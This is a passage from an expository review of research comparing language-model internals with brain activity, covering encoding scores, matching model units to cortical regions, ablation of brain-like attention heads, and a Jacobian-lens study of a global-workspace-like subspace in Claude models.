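A high score shows that some weighted sum of the model's activations carries information that is also present in the voxel's response, but not how either system produced that information or what it does with it. For example, the clock and pizza networks for modular addition both place numbers on circles. If they use the same frequencies, a regression could predict one network's number representations from the other's almost perfectly, even though the clock network then multiplies these representations and the pizza network averages them.

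Natural stories make the problem worse because meaning, grammar and word choice vary together. Guo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features. GPT-4 sorted the features by type, and two graduate students checked the sorting. In one middle layer of GPT-2 XL, all the features together scored 0.304 at predicting brain activity. The semantic features alone scored 0.285, and all the other features combined scored 0.189. Features with different functions can therefore predict some of the same brain activity.

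In Marr's terms, a good encoding score is evidence that two systems represent similar information, but weak evidence that they follow the same steps.

### Matching parts of a model to parts of the cortex

Researchers have also tried to match smaller parts of a model to particular brain regions. Sun, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (2024) for BERT and three generations of Llama, using scans of 59 people who heard one story. They reduced each model's activity to 64 typical time courses and assigned every unit to the time course that contributed most to its activity. They then fitted the time courses to the activity in each voxel, which linked each group of units to a map of the brain.

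These maps usually covered several known brain networks. For example, one group in Llama 3 was associated with higher activity in the language network and two salience networks, and with lower activity in part of the visual cortex. The maps from all four models tended to involve the same brain networks. This could be due to the story rather than the models, since every model read the same text. The grouping also depends on the residual stream's arbitrary axes, as does the language localizer's selection.

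Guo and colleagues made a more specific prediction. They divided semantic features into five kinds, such as emotional and spatial, and the language network into five regions. They used three earlier neuroscience projects to predict which ten of the 25 combinations would be strongest. Seven combinations were statistically significant, and six of these were among the ten predicted. If the seven had been distributed at random, the chance of six or more being among the predicted ten would be 0.7 per cent.

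That calculation treats the combinations as independent, although neighbouring regions often respond alike. The paper's list of significant combinations has eight entries, not seven, though all eight were predicted. The dataset had no language localizer, so the researchers used a group map of the language network. Lipkin and colleagues found that such maps can blur differences between people. The result is still encouraging, because ratings of single words for properties such as concreteness matched the predictions much less well (a rank correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.72).

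However, this study maps the cortex. It matches the model's features to brain regions by function and doesn't show how those features are arranged in the model. Features about concrete things best predicted activity in the posterior temporal cortex, but they don't have to be close together in the model.

*The Mind's Transformer* (Chen and Sivakumar, 2026) compares how well different states within a transformer block predict activity in each part of the brain. It covers 13 intermediate states per block, from the first normalisation through attention to the MLP, in 21 models from five families. Early attention states best predicted sensory areas, while later MLP states best predicted association areas, which combine information from several senses. Chen and Sivakumar describe this pattern as an echo of the cortex's processing hierarchy.

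They also report that intermediate states predicted over 90 per cent of voxels in sensory and language regions better than the hidden states researchers normally use. But if the usual hidden state is one of the 13 and all 13 are equally good, noise alone would make one of the other 12 the best predictor in 12/13 of voxels, or 92 per cent. The size of the improvement is therefore better evidence than the number of voxels.

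A result about rotary position embeddings is harder to attribute to chance. This technique rotates a head's queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that attention can depend on the distance between tokens. Queries with the rotation were the best predictor for 74 per cent of the auditory cortex, compared with 8 per cent for queries without it. Chen and Sivakumar call this the first neurobiological validation of the technique. But a rotated query also carries information about the word's position in the text, and activity in a listener's auditory cortex could change over time for unrelated reasons. The result therefore doesn't show that the auditory cortex does anything like rotating a query.

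### Brain alignment as convergent evolution

If many models become more brain-like as they improve, brains and models might have arrived at the same solution independently. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, using 36 language models and 594 vision models. They compared the models with brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two systems group the same stimuli.

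Models with higher benchmark scores were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Shen and colleagues also followed Pythia models through training. The models' similarity to the brain levelled off after about 10 per cent of training, when their scores on two language tests had reached only about half their final values. The researchers suggest that brain-like representations may be a step towards better performance.

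The order of events is weak evidence for this. A model could learn early which words name people, animals or food, and this would make it more similar to the brain whether or not its later abilities depend on that knowledge. Alignment in the middle layers also fell somewhat after the first 10 per cent of training, while the models continued to improve.

The inputs also differed, since people saw photographs while the language models read a short caption for each one. Similarity between the models and the brain is good evidence that both distinguish a beach from a kitchen, but little evidence of how people process language. The language models aligned strongly with the limbic and default mode networks, which aren't specific to language. CKA can also be high for quite different systems, as it was for two unrelated language models in the fingerprint study.

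It is also questionable to call the similarity convergence, because models that learn from text people wrote didn't develop fully independently of human brains. Nor did the models all show the same pattern. Shen and colleagues grouped them by which brain regions they matched at which depth, and the groups differed mainly in architecture.

### Removing the brain-like heads

Removing a model's most brain-like parts is a more direct test of whether similarity to the brain identifies the parts its performance depends on. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues did this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (September 2026) with 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters.

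People and language models completed eight kinds of abstract pattern. People saw seven icons in an arrangement such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, in this case B. The models received versions with words or symbols after three solved examples. The human data came from an earlier experiment that recruited 25 adults and recorded their eye movements and EEG (electrical activity at the scalp). The researchers used the EEG signal from 17 frontal electrodes during the 600 milliseconds after a person's gaze landed on an icon.

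They compared heads with brains by representational similarity analysis instead of regression. For each pair of patterns $p$ and $q$, they computed how different the average brain responses were:

$$D_{pq} = 1 - r(e_p, e_q),$$

where $e_p$ is the average EEG waveform for pattern $p$. Eight patterns give 28 pairs. They made a similar list for each attention head from its outputs, and the head's brain score was the rank correlation between the two lists. This method doesn't fit any weights, so it can't improve the match by picking a favourable combination of units.

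They also measured each head's causal effect by running the model on a prompt with a scrambled pattern, inserting that head's normal output, and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose. This effect was almost unrelated to the brain score, with an average correlation of 0.017 across models and a maximum of 0.077.

The researchers then switched off heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number of random heads:

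| Order of removal | Largest extra loss compared with random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Representation of the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing the brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so they matter. But resemblance to the brain was a poor guide to which heads matter most. The comparison somewhat favours the first row, because the researchers chose that row's heads for their effect on the same kind of task.

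Many of the brain-like heads had one of two attention profiles. "Repetition" heads attended to repeated symbols, and removing them lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads did. "Novelty" heads attended to the symbol that occurred only once. Their attention correlated with where people looked in all 17 models, with an average correlation of 0.37, but removing them generally lowered accuracy less than removing random heads did. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50 per cent.

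In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs once is also the answer. People may have looked at it because it was unusual or because they had worked out the solution, and the data can't separate the two. In either case, an attention head can attend to the same thing as a person without the model depending on that head for the answer.

Two problems could make the brain-like heads look less important than they are. The brain score relies on a single list of 28 values, averaged over people, and noise in that list would push its correlation with anything else towards zero. Other heads may also compensate for the ones removed, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that other brain signals might identify other heads.

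They also cite evidence suggesting that brain-like information matters to models. In a 2026 study by Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva, models trained to be a poor match for brain activity became worse at other tasks. The language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues localized were both important to the model and more brain-like than random units. These results are compatible with the September study, because brain-like information can be useful to a model even if the heads that best match a particular recording aren't the ones it relies on most.

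### A workspace defined by its function

Researchers can also compare models and brains without brain recordings, by testing whether part of a model behaves as a theory says part of the brain should. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took this approach with global workspace theory in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness, and that a small selection of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action.

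The researchers looked for information that a model could put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they computed how a small change in the residual stream affects its final state, at the same position and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying this matrix by the model's output matrix $W_U$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average, the direction for "France" makes the model more likely to say "France" now or later. This tool is called the Jacobian lens. The "J-space" consists of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

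They then tested five properties that the theory attributes to the workspace, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In most of the tests, they swapped one concept's direction for another's and left the rest of the activation alone:

| Property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of a sport, and the researchers swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It names rugby |
| Deliberate control | The model must think about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" appears in the J-space |
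| Internal reasoning | For the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" becomes "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6; such swaps worked in 70% of 50 similar prompts |
| Flexible use | The same swap of "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | All three answers change; across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked |
| Selectivity | "Spanish" becomes "French" while the model reads a Spanish passage | It calls the passage French but continues it in Spanish |

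The first result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The other results aren't, and selectivity is especially informative. The same swap changes the model's reports about the passage but not its ability to continue it, so the J-space can't simply hold all the model's information about the language. Flexible use has weaker support, since fewer than half of the swaps worked at normal strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space to begin with, such as small numbers.

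Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. The researchers represented an unspoken intermediate step, such as "spider", without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the J-space.

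Unlike encoding models, these experiments provide evidence about how the system uses the information. They show that a model has several workspace-like functions, but not that it has a counterpart to a particular brain area. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) explicitly don't claim that the model has the full architecture the theory ascribes to the brain, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

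### Where the workspace is

The J-space's directions carry meaningful content only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. The lens shows mostly noise in earlier layers and mostly the next word in later ones. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. When the researchers disabled the top 1 per cent of these heads, the model could report an injected concept 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Disabling random heads in the same layers had no such effect.

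Within those layers, however, the J-space is a set of directions in ordinary units that also carry other information, not a separate part of the network. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the neuronal version of the theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop. That version predicts dedicated neurons with long axons, which are most common in the prefrontal cortex and other association areas. They still consider the discovery a landmark, and regard such details of implementation as largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have a workspace.

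Other parts of the brain's architecture are missing or uncertain. The brain's workspace sustains its contents through loops between areas, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) also didn't find clearly separate modules that feed the workspace. The theory predicts that information enters the workspace abruptly, in an all-or-nothing way. When the researchers blended two country names into one ambiguous input, early layers represented the mixture, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model, the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache, who had asked for such a test, consider the result a step towards demonstrating this "ignition", but not a full demonstration.

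The experiments used Claude models of different sizes, not copies trained from different random seeds. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, but neither study shows how much the workspace varies between seeds. The lens is well suited to measuring this variation because it scores each token in the vocabulary, and those scores don't depend on the residual stream's arbitrary axes. Two retrained models with the same vocabulary would each have a direction for "France", and researchers could find it without first matching neurons or heads. They could then check whether the workspace begins at the same depth in both models, and whether the heads that distribute its contents in one have counterparts in the other.
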